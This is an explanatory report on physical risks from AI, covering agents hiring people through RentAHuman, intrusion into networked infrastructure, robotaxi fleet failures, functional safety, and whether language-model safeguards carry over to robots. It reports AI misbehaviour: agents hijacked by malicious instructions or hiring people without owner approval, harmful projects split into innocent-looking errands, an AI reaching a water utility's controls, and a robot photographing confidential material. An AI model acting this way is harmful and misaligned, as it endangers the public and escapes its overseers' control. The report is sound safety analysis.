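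An AI company can identify a dangerous user months before an attack and still fail to stop them. In June 2025 OpenAI identified a Canadian user's account for "furtherance of violent activities", considered alerting the police, and banned the user. The user got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. O'Brien doesn't report that the chatbot encouraged the attack, so this isn't a case of AI causing harm through a person.

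### People for hire

An AI can pay people to act for it without having to win their trust. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026). It has nearly 600,000 registered workers, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The agent needs money, an account and the ability to write clear instructions. The worker can turn the job down and the website can remove it, but only if they can tell that something is wrong.

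AI hires far fewer people than the number of sign-ups suggests. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings, with room for 12,049 workers in total. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties" on the day the listings were collected, so that figure and Semafor's probably count places for workers rather than listings. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded.

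It's also hard to tell how many of the employers were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings to channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too. The site labelled 300 of the listings as coming from humans, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to know who was hiring them.

Three months later, YeckehZaare counted 779 genuine task listings in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), nearly all of them on RentAHuman. About half (48.5%) required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these were posted under 20 displayed names. Since the labels had been so unreliable in February, the low number doesn't prove that agents had lost interest. But more than half of the 779 listings had been cancelled, and two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. YeckehZaare examined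 the content of the listings but did not check whether anyone did the work.

Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of plainly abusive request, including account fraud, impersonation and paid reconnaissance. None of the six involves injuring anyone, although reconnaissance could help someone who meant to. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. They also cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on an ordinary freelancing site involved abuse, so the problem is largely an old one.

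The researchers describe three ways such a marketplace could become dangerous. A person could use an agent to automate abuse, and they found direct evidence of abusive listings posted through software. An agent could hire someone in a way its owner never approved, but they found only suggestive evidence of this. An attacker could also hijack an agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The system's design allows this, but they did not observe it.

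Deception is probably the most worrying version of this route. A worker sees one task but not its purpose, so an agent could in principle divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters therefore have to assess combinations of harmless-looking steps. That is much harder than checking listings one at a time, and a website can't do it if the agent hires some of its workers elsewhere.

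### Services that make or ship things

An agent that can pay can also buy from ordinary businesses, which already have the staff and machines to make and deliver goods. It has to choose the right product, give an address and pass any seller checks. People can stop the order when they review it, approve the payment or make the delivery.

There is very little evidence of harm by this route. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. This case was harmless and overlaps with the hiring of individuals. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called "Clawdia" that used a software channel to request an urgent delivery, but they couldn't rule out that a human was operating it.

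The serious concern is that an AI agent could order dangerous goods, such as custom-made biological materials. An order can look the same whether a person or an agent placed it, so safety depends mainly on how well the seller checks the product and the customer. A robot body would make no difference to those checks.

### Does a capable AI need robots?

Semafor notes that AI safety activists have long warned that disembodied agents could pose an existential threat by paying humans to work for them. There are already many connected machines and many people willing to take instructions, so an AI that was good enough at using the machines or recruiting the people could cause physical harm without robots. If so, a risk category built around robots would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

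The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit that promotes research on robot safety, disagrees about how much this dependence on people matters. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, its paper on the subject, describes the need to convince humans as a bottleneck. An AI without a body would have to talk people into performing key parts of an attack, whereas a sufficiently capable robot could perform every part itself. The Institute concedes that today's most advanced systems would "certainly" find it easier to get humans to act than to control a robot, but it expects this to change as companies invest billions of dollars in general-purpose robots.

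The Institute's main example is the Gemini lawsuit, which doesn't fit its argument well. The Institute writes that the need for a human to act on its behalf would not have stopped an embodied AI from inflicting harm. But according to the lawsuit, Gavalas followed the AI's instructions, and the plan failed because the truck never appeared. A robot sent to the same place would also have found no truck. Gavalas died a few days later, so the AI's dependence on a person didn't prevent a death.

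The bottleneck is that people can refuse. Most people would refuse if a chatbot told them to drive to an airport with knives, and Gavalas was deep in delusion, according to the lawsuit. Refusal protects well against openly violent tasks but poorly against tasks that look innocent, because the worker doesn't know there is anything to refuse. A robot would help a hostile AI most with acts that an informed person would reject and that the AI couldn't disguise. This claim is narrower than the Institute's, but it identifies something that a body adds.

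Robots also have a reliability problem. The Institute reports that robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks. A robot that completed each step 80% of the time would finish a five-step plan about a third of the time, and five equally reliable hired strangers would do no better. For now, replacing the people with robots would remove the risk that someone refuses, but much of the risk of failure would remain.

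The Monterrey case offers more, though limited, support for the argument that AI can cause physical harm without robots. Claude reached the edge of a system that supplies water to a large metropolitan area, and no person had to agree to perform a physical act, but a password stopped it. The Cooling Tower result suggests that such barriers may hold less often as models improve, but nobody has shown that a model can get past a defended plant's staff and protective equipment and then cause damage.

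The case also makes it unclear what counts as a "body". A waterworks with automatic pumps is a robot under Calo's definition, so an AI that took control of one would in effect gain a body. For this kind of hazard, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy ratings work better than a rule about robots, because the damage depends on what the AI can control, not on whether it was built with that control.

### Comparing the routes with a robot

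The comparison below is a judgement from a handful of cases, and better evidence could easily change parts of it.

| Route | Speed | Scale | Traceability | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked equipment | Hours or more to get in, then possibly seconds | A whole plant or the area it serves | Digital records may survive, but the attacker can stay hidden | High at a well-defended site, low at a neglected one |
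| Persuaded people | Days to weeks | One person per act, but a chatbot can talk to many | Chat records and a human witness | High for most people, lower for vulnerable ones |
| Hired or deceived people | Hours to days | Many small tasks at once | Payment records and witnesses, but an obscure employer | High if the purpose is obvious, low if it is hidden |
| Making and shipping services | Usually days | Limited by money, stock and checks | Orders, payments and addresses | Depends on the seller |
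| A robot acting directly | Seconds, once it is in place | Usually one place per machine | A machine at the scene, perhaps with records | Depends on who is nearby and how fast it moves |

Software's clearest advantage over robots is scale. A single robot can hurt only the people within its reach, although someone who hijacked a fleet would control many robots at once. An intruder in a plant's control system could affect everyone who depends on the plant. Hiring people also scales, but only to a limited extent. Some RentAHuman listings had room for 500 workers, but they were for small social-media jobs, not physically dangerous work.

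It isn't clear whether harm is easier to trace when it involves a robot or an AI without a body. Investigators recovered hundreds of files from the Mexican intrusions and still don't know who the attacker was. Hired workers can tell the police what they did but may not know who asked them to, and JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can be a party to a contract. A robot at least leaves hardware behind, but the Physical AI Safety Institute notes that companies have good reasons to run a robot's model on the machine itself, to avoid network delays and dropped connections. The developer might then see less of what the machine was asked to do than it would with a chatbot in the cloud.

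A robot is easier to stop in one respect, because people nearby can see it. An organiser could grab the runaway robot dog in *Project Fetch*, while nobody walking past the Monterrey utility would have noticed anything wrong. But software usually takes longer to put anyone in danger, because the intruder has to find the controls, the worker has to read the listing, or the parcel has to arrive. A robot already near someone can skip these steps. At one metre per second, it would reach a person two metres away in two seconds.

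## How do failures change when software controls a body?

Developers limit the damage an AI agent can do mainly by testing it in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system it will work on), previewing its actions in a dry run, logging what it does, and rolling back changes that turn out badly. One argument for giving robots their own risk category is that these protections are dependable for digital actions but only approximate for physical ones. For example, a developer can test a software agent on an exact copy of a database, but can't build an exact copy of a kitchen with a toddler in it to test a robot.

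| Protection | Digital action | Physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An exact copy of files and programs | A simulator that approximates friction, light and people |
| Dry run | A list of the changes the software would make | A predicted movement, which may differ from the real one |
| Log | The commands and the resulting state of the system | The commands and what the sensors detected |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the system | Sometimes possible for objects, impossible for many injuries |

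The argument is mostly right about testing and time limits, but it makes digital actions sound easier to undo than they are.

### Simulators, sensors and logs

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. Suppose a simulator assumes a dry road, on which a car braking hard from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs about 25 metres. Another million simulated runs wouldn't expose the error, because every run would assume a dry road. Tests on real roads might expose it, but they are slow, and nobody can ethically stage the most important ones, such as a child running out in front of the car.

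A sensor error can make a safety measure fail and also make its log wrong. Suppose a safety filter stops a robot arm whenever someone comes within half a metre. A worker is standing 40 centimetres away, but because of glare the camera software estimates 80. The filter lets the arm move, and the log records that the arm stayed at a safe distance. Adding a different kind of sensor would help, unless the same conditions affect both. Anthropic's test drone had a similar problem when it flew into a wall that its map showed as a doorway.

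### Deadlines and dangerous stops

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. If the software needs help and a remote assistant takes five seconds to reply, the car has gone about 70 metres. A bank's software can hold a payment while someone checks it, but a moving car can't stop instantly to wait for an answer, so its protections have to work in time without outside help.

When software goes wrong, the safest response is often to stop it. But if a drone hovering at 20 metres cuts its motors, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h. It needs to land instead, which requires working motors and some information about what is below, so the safe response can also fail.

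Two-legged robots have the same problem because they need power to stay upright. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 25 km/h. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by giving its robots a heavy wheeled base instead of legs.

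### Digital actions that can't be undone

Some digital actions are just as permanent as physical ones. Once a stranger has copied a leaked medical file, deleting the original doesn't remove the copy. Cryptocurrency transfers, unlike some card payments, usually can't be reversed. Sandboxes can also fail, as AISI found when agents in a cyber evaluation attacked real people and organisations.

Many physical actions are easy to reverse. A warehouse robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can move it back. Rollback depends on whether the effects stay within something the operator controls. An operator can restore a file deleted from a backed-up server but can't reliably take back one emailed to a stranger.

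The stronger difference is that software agents can more often be paused before they do something permanent. A company can hold an agent's large payments overnight or keep its emails in an outbox until someone approves them. This doesn't work for every digital task, since a delay can ruin an automated share trade, and some robots can wait too. But a machine moving among people often has to act immediately, and the result may be an injury. Having to act immediately when the result may be permanent is much more common for robots than for software agents, although it isn't unique to them.

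### One fault in 10,000 robots

A correlated failure happens when many machines fail in the same way at the same time because they share software, a network or a supplier. If a company has 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping on any given day, and the faults are independent, then one robot stops per day on average. On about 37% of days, none stop. Five or more stop on the same day about once every nine months, and ten or more about once in 25,000 years.

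Now suppose all the robots depend on one program, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day and stops every robot when it fails. The long-run average is still one stopped robot a day. But on almost every day none stop, and about once every 27 years all 10,000 stop together. The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number varies, rises from 1 to 100.

A good safety record would be weak evidence that this second company is safe. It has a 69% chance of going its first ten years without a failure, while the company with independent faults would have about 3,650 in the same period, so anyone comparing their records would probably worry about the wrong fleet.

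The shared fault is worse when harm grows faster than the number of stopped robots. One stalled car is a nuisance, but hundreds could block every route to a hospital. If each stopped robot only inconvenienced one customer, the shared fault would cause the same total inconvenience over the long run as the independent faults. A mass failure can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with it. A crew that can collect 20 robots a day would easily keep up with the independent faults, but would take 500 days to collect all 10,000 robots.

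Software agents can fail together too, because thousands of them may run on the same model. But unlike a stopped browsing agent, a stopped car stays in the road until someone moves it.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has had several faults that were shared across its fleet. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes a recall of 3,791 cars that began after an empty robotaxi failed to stop for a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026. Regulators estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect. But because Waymo owned them all and could update them remotely, every car had an interim fix by the end of that day, whereas when one human driver learns to avoid floods, other drivers don't automatically learn it too.

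Shared fixes can also fail everywhere at once. Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because some had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. US regulators later reopened the matter, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Companies can reduce the danger of a bad update by sending it to a few machines first, but this gives no protection if the shared network fails or an attacker gains control of it.

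### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion.

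Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute from autonomous cars that need help, and normally receive 30. If a power cut raises the number to 90, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits five minutes for an answer. The system has spare capacity when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Staff might have to move one car before they could free the next, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately. Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the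 city but that it wasn't clear how many were on the road, so there is no good estimate of the share that stalled.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, as reported in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). CarExpert reports that the Wuhan fleet had about 1,000 cars and that the outage lasted about two hours. Roughly a tenth of the fleet therefore failed in one evening, which independent faults could not plausibly explain.

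Police said nobody was injured. But Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind, and CarExpert cites a report of at least three accidents. Some passengers could open the doors but hesitated to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

The exact cause remains unclear. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication problem or software flaw might have triggered a "safe stop" in each car. If they are right, the cars did what their designers intended, but the designers had not allowed for so many stopping at once. In response, China suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026).

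### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Robotaxi crash counts mean little without the distance driven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per mile was falling.

US regulators require companies to report driverless crashes, including minor bumps that a human driver would never report to the police. A fair comparison with human drivers has to leave these out. To do this, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for police to have normally recorded them (Carrier Management, 2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares the Waymo crashes among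 that 22% with police records for human drivers in the same places.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, based on the same federal reports and on methods its staff have published in peer-reviewed journals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Claims data don't depend on judgements about which crashes the police would have recorded.

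| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | More than 270 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

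IIHS found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. However, Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the overall human rate, about two crashes would be expected over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the Austin result substantially.

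Waymo's results depend partly on how it estimates the human crash rate. It raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. This correction is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes up to March 2026 would fall from 82% to about 73%. Waymo also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

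Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that files federal reports, found nobody inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes. In a comparison limited to more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44%. Exposing fewer people to crashes is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

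Jang's study shows how driverless cars' crashes differ, but not how often they happen, because most companies don't publish their mileage. A smaller share of the crashes involve only one vehicle, and in rear-end collisions the driverless car is far less likely to be the one that hits the other. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written descriptions of crashes, and found that its classifications tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang therefore relied on the damage records for the rear-end result.

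Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human rate in the US as about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 270 million miles. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, while the IIHS and Waymo comparisons exclude freeways.

The lack of freeway crash data became important in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of its cars had entered the same closed construction zone, although the company had made corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so even a freeway crash rate would not have revealed the problem. The crash data are good evidence that Waymo's cars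 are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but much weaker evidence that the fleet has no rare shared fault.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Injury figures for factory robots are harder to interpret. Cars have odometers, but employers don't routinely record how many hours people spend within reach of a robot arm, so even a complete count of injuries wouldn't give a reliable injury rate. Many industrial arms also work behind fences. A low number of injuries may be due more to the fences than to the arms, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if the same machines worked among people. People are most exposed when they go inside the fence to clean, repair or reprogram the robot.

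Humanoids have hardly any safety record. Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The newspaper also reported that one danced out of control in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The manufacturers' statement is weak evidence of safety, since they have an interest in their robots appearing safe and few of the machines work close to people. Humanoids from the American company Agility, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

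Some robots will be much less dangerous than others. Brad Porter, head of the robot maker Cobot, points out that his wheeled machines move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for mines and building sites, argues that robots can make work safer by taking people's place near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that weight, speed, strength and location are better guides to danger than a humanlike shape.

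### How functional safety limits risk

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a machine's protective functions will work with a stated reliability. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a factory arm hitting a worker. They estimate how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are nearby, and whether they could get out of the way. These estimates determine how reliable the protection must be. For the arm, a laser scanner might cut power to the motors whenever someone comes within two metres.

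The scanner works separately from the arm's main controller, so it can stop the arm even if the controller sends a disastrous command. Engineers therefore don't have to predict every mistake the controller might make, as long as they can show that the scanner, its wiring and the power switch will work.

Safety standards express the required reliability as a number. One common level, SIL 2 (for "safety integrity level"), allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation. For a scanner that stops a robot arm when someone comes near, a dangerous failure means that the scanner no longer protects people. It leads to an injury only if the arm then endangers someone. The limit is strict for one machine, but 10,000 machines running day and night accumulate a million hours in about four days, so it would allow almost one dangerous failure every four days across the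 fleet.

Engineers often improve reliability by adding a second safeguard. If each of two scanners has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if 2% of failures have a cause that disables both scanners, such as dust, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 48,000, or 21 times higher. Functional safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A shared program creates the same problem across a fleet of robots.

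Engineers can measure how often a switch sticks and list what happens when it does, but learned controllers are hard to certify this way. Although a neural network doesn't wear out, it may fail every time it encounters a particular combination of lighting, clothing and posture, and never otherwise. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that combination occurs, which can change when the robot moves to another building.

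Testing can help, but it takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers need about three million hours of operation without one. That is about 340 years for a single robot. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in less than two weeks, but so short a test could miss some conditions, such as snow if it ran in summer. An update to the network can also make earlier results obsolete.

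The usual solution is to let the learned controller run the robot and have a simpler safety system stop it when necessary. This works well for a fenced arm with a reliable off switch, but less well for a humanoid that falls when it loses power. An international standards panel is still working on rules for that problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. A distance limit also doesn't ensure that a robot's actions are sensible. A robot could stay well away from a child while putting a pan of hot oil within the child's reach.

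A robot that stopped every time someone came within two metres would also be of little use in a room shared with people, so companies are building protections that interpret the scene. Nvidia has announced a safety system that is meant to stop a humanoid only when conditions are dangerous. Fort Robotics wants robots to receive trustworthy information about where a person is and how they are standing. Recognising people and their posture usually requires a learned model, so the certification problem may return in the protection itself. If the model misses someone crouching behind a trolley, the robot may not stop, and engineers have no generally accepted way to certify how rarely that will happen.

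## Do a language model's safeguards still work when it controls a robot?

Companies that sell chatbots train them to refuse dangerous requests. If those refusals also governed a robot's movements, robots would need fewer safeguards of their own, and the case for a separate risk category would be weaker. The evidence so far suggests that language models retain much of their knowledge of danger when they control robots, but apply it less reliably to camera images than to written text. Few of the experiments involved a moving robot, so they can't show how often this weakness would lead to injuries.

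### Collisions and context

Robot safety engineers have traditionally tried to keep machines from hitting people, or at least to limit the force when they do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" for the wider problem of getting a robot to respect the many common-sense limits that apply in ordinary places, which nobody could list in full.

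Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot pouring boiling water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A collision detector might not trigger, because the arm touches nobody. To pour safely, the robot has to detect the hand, predict that the water would burn it, and stop in time.

Safety can depend on context for chatbots as well as robots, though Barez contrasts the two and calls chatbot safety absolute, since a chatbot shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe. The right answer to a question about a drug dose, for example, can depend on who will take the drug. But a chatbot usually gets such facts from the conversation, if it gets them at all, whereas a robot has to get them from its surroundings.

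### Why a refusal may not reach the arm

To make a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers often fine-tune an existing model so that the least-used tokens in its vocabulary represent movements, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. A model that outputs only movement tokens can't write "I can't help with that", as a chatbot can. If every training recording shows a robot arm carrying out its instruction, the model also has no example of an arm refusing one. The model's earlier safety training may still influence its movements, but developers can't assume that it will.

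A harmless-sounding instruction may also be dangerous because of the scene in which the robot carries it out. A filter that reads only the user's instructions will let "Pour the water" through, so the model has to detect any danger from the image. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety lab called Convergent Robotics, cite evidence that alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) transfers poorly from text to models that also take in images.

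A language model can also refuse in text while the robot still acts, because different components may produce the words and the movements. Suppose a language model plans the task and a VLA moves the arm. The planner might write that a person's hand is too close while the VLA finishes a movement it began two seconds earlier. The arm won't stop unless some software connects the warning to the motors. Alt and colleagues note that researchers have found models that identify a risk in the abstract but fail to act safely in a concrete situation.

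Barez and *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on embodied AI, both report that robots also inherit language models' vulnerability to manipulation.

### An early test in words

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known studies, but its results for particular models are out of date because it tested four chatbots available in December 2023. The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, then asked it to rate the difficulty and acceptability of 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary chores. They ran each version of the prompt once, and no robot carried out the tasks.

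| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Ratings of impossible tasks as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The "impossible" tasks included sorting criminals from other people by appearance. Azeem and colleagues judged all four models unsafe for general use on a robot. They treated a single failure as enough to rule a model out, much as an aircraft maker would stop test flights after one critical part failed.

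The acceptability column is the strongest part of this evidence. The feasibility column counts a chatbot as failing if it says a robot could carry out a harmful task, even though a chatbot can correctly judge a task feasible without approving it. About a fifth of all decisions were wrong when the prompt asked only about difficulty, compared with about an eighth when it also asked about acceptability. Raising the question of harm seems to have helped, though a single run isn't enough to establish by how much.

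All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" when the prompt used that term. But ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, and all four accepted moving a person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. You would expect these results if the models had learned to reject alarming words better than harmful situations. That would be a problem for robots, which will mostly have to respond to situations.

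The study also tested GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination. GPT-3.5, for example, gave blind and paralysed people low trust ratings as task partners. Such ratings are offensive coming from a chatbot, and a robot that used them to decide whom to help or how close to stand would also treat people differently in person.

### Google's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has built a series of semantic safety tests called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, and reports results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models. These were leading models in September 2025, but their developers have since replaced them.

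The researchers started from injury reports by American emergency departments so that the dangers would be realistic. An AI model turned the reports into 319 short written scenarios and prompts for 287 generated videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. A separate set of 164 images tested whether a model could stay within a particular robot's physical limits. For instance, one robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model has to point only at objects the robot may handle.

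| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | Up to 74% correct |
| Recognise risks in video | Accuracy gap with text of 27% for Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only at objects the robot may handle | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

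The leading models evidently had a lot of knowledge about how people get hurt. They did worse on tasks that required identifying a danger by sight, predicting the effect of an action or accounting for a gripper's shape. So training them on more text about injuries probably wouldn't fix the main weakness.

The researchers chose rare cases near the edge of safety, so these figures aren't error rates for everyday use. But robots act so often that even a low error rate matters. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right will make 100 mistakes a day.

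Judging when to intervene is harder still. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, but water poured from 20 centimetres above a hand reaches it in about 0.2 seconds. Smaller models respond faster and can run on the robot itself, but they generally scored lower. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likeliest injury. A company could therefore quote a large model's safety score but install a smaller model that would score lower.

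### Newer models and newer tests

Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a successor to its robot reasoning model, in July 2026. The model processes video, plans a task and hands the movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following physical safety limits and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let the robot resume once the area was clear.

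*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a test for models that supervise other robot software. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities it covers: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a stop when hardware fails or a person is too near, keeping the vision-language-action (VLA) model from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asking a human when an instruction is unclear. This test resembles the kettle problem more than a multiple-choice question does, because the model has to act on the danger as well as identify it.

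Google made both the model and the tests, so its claims need outside confirmation. Google DeepMind's own model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic test necessary but insufficient, because testing a model doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

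According to the model card, ER 2 complies with Google's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it is based on. Fine-tuning a model for robotics evidently doesn't have to erase its refusals. But those policies cover harmful content, and ER 2 outputs text, so the result doesn't show whether a model would keep its refusals after the more drastic change of being trained to output movements.

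Other researchers are making their tests more like real robot work. SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether language-model agents plan tasks safely. Its successors include *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which covers both understanding a risk and responding to it; *CAPSafe* (2026), which covers actions and plans whose safety depends on context; and *RT-Safe* (2026), which adds real-time pressure. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots that general models such as GPT and Claude control directly, and argues that earlier studies of such robots covered too few situations.

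### A camera and a confidential document

Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, by Sharrock and colleagues, put language models in charge of a robot and included a test involving confidential material. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, Claude photographed the material with the robot's camera and gave the picture to the user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The Institute concludes that the safeguard is shallow because the model has learned not to write secrets down but has not learned a general rule against disclosing them.

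A less troubling possibility is that Claude didn't recognise the material as confidential, or couldn't read it from the robot's position. In that case, its rule about secrets would have carried over to the robot, and the failure was in its vision. The harm to the document's owner is the same either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose between improving safety training and improving vision. A tester could find out by asking the model what the picture showed before asking it to share the picture.

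### The Institute's case that safeguards don't transfer

The Physical AI Safety Institute cites the Butter-Bench result in support of its broader argument that nobody should expect chatbot safeguards to hold in a setting as unfamiliar as a robot's, because they are already brittle in long or unusual conversations. Developers could retrain the safeguards for robots, but the training would have to cover a wide range of situations, and collecting examples costs much more for robots than for text.

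The Institute adds that a robot model is more than a language model connected to motors. Some have a separate network for movement, and others generate actions by a process closer to image generation. A safeguard that works on a text-generating network may not apply to those parts. If the model runs on the robot itself, an owner could also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning it.

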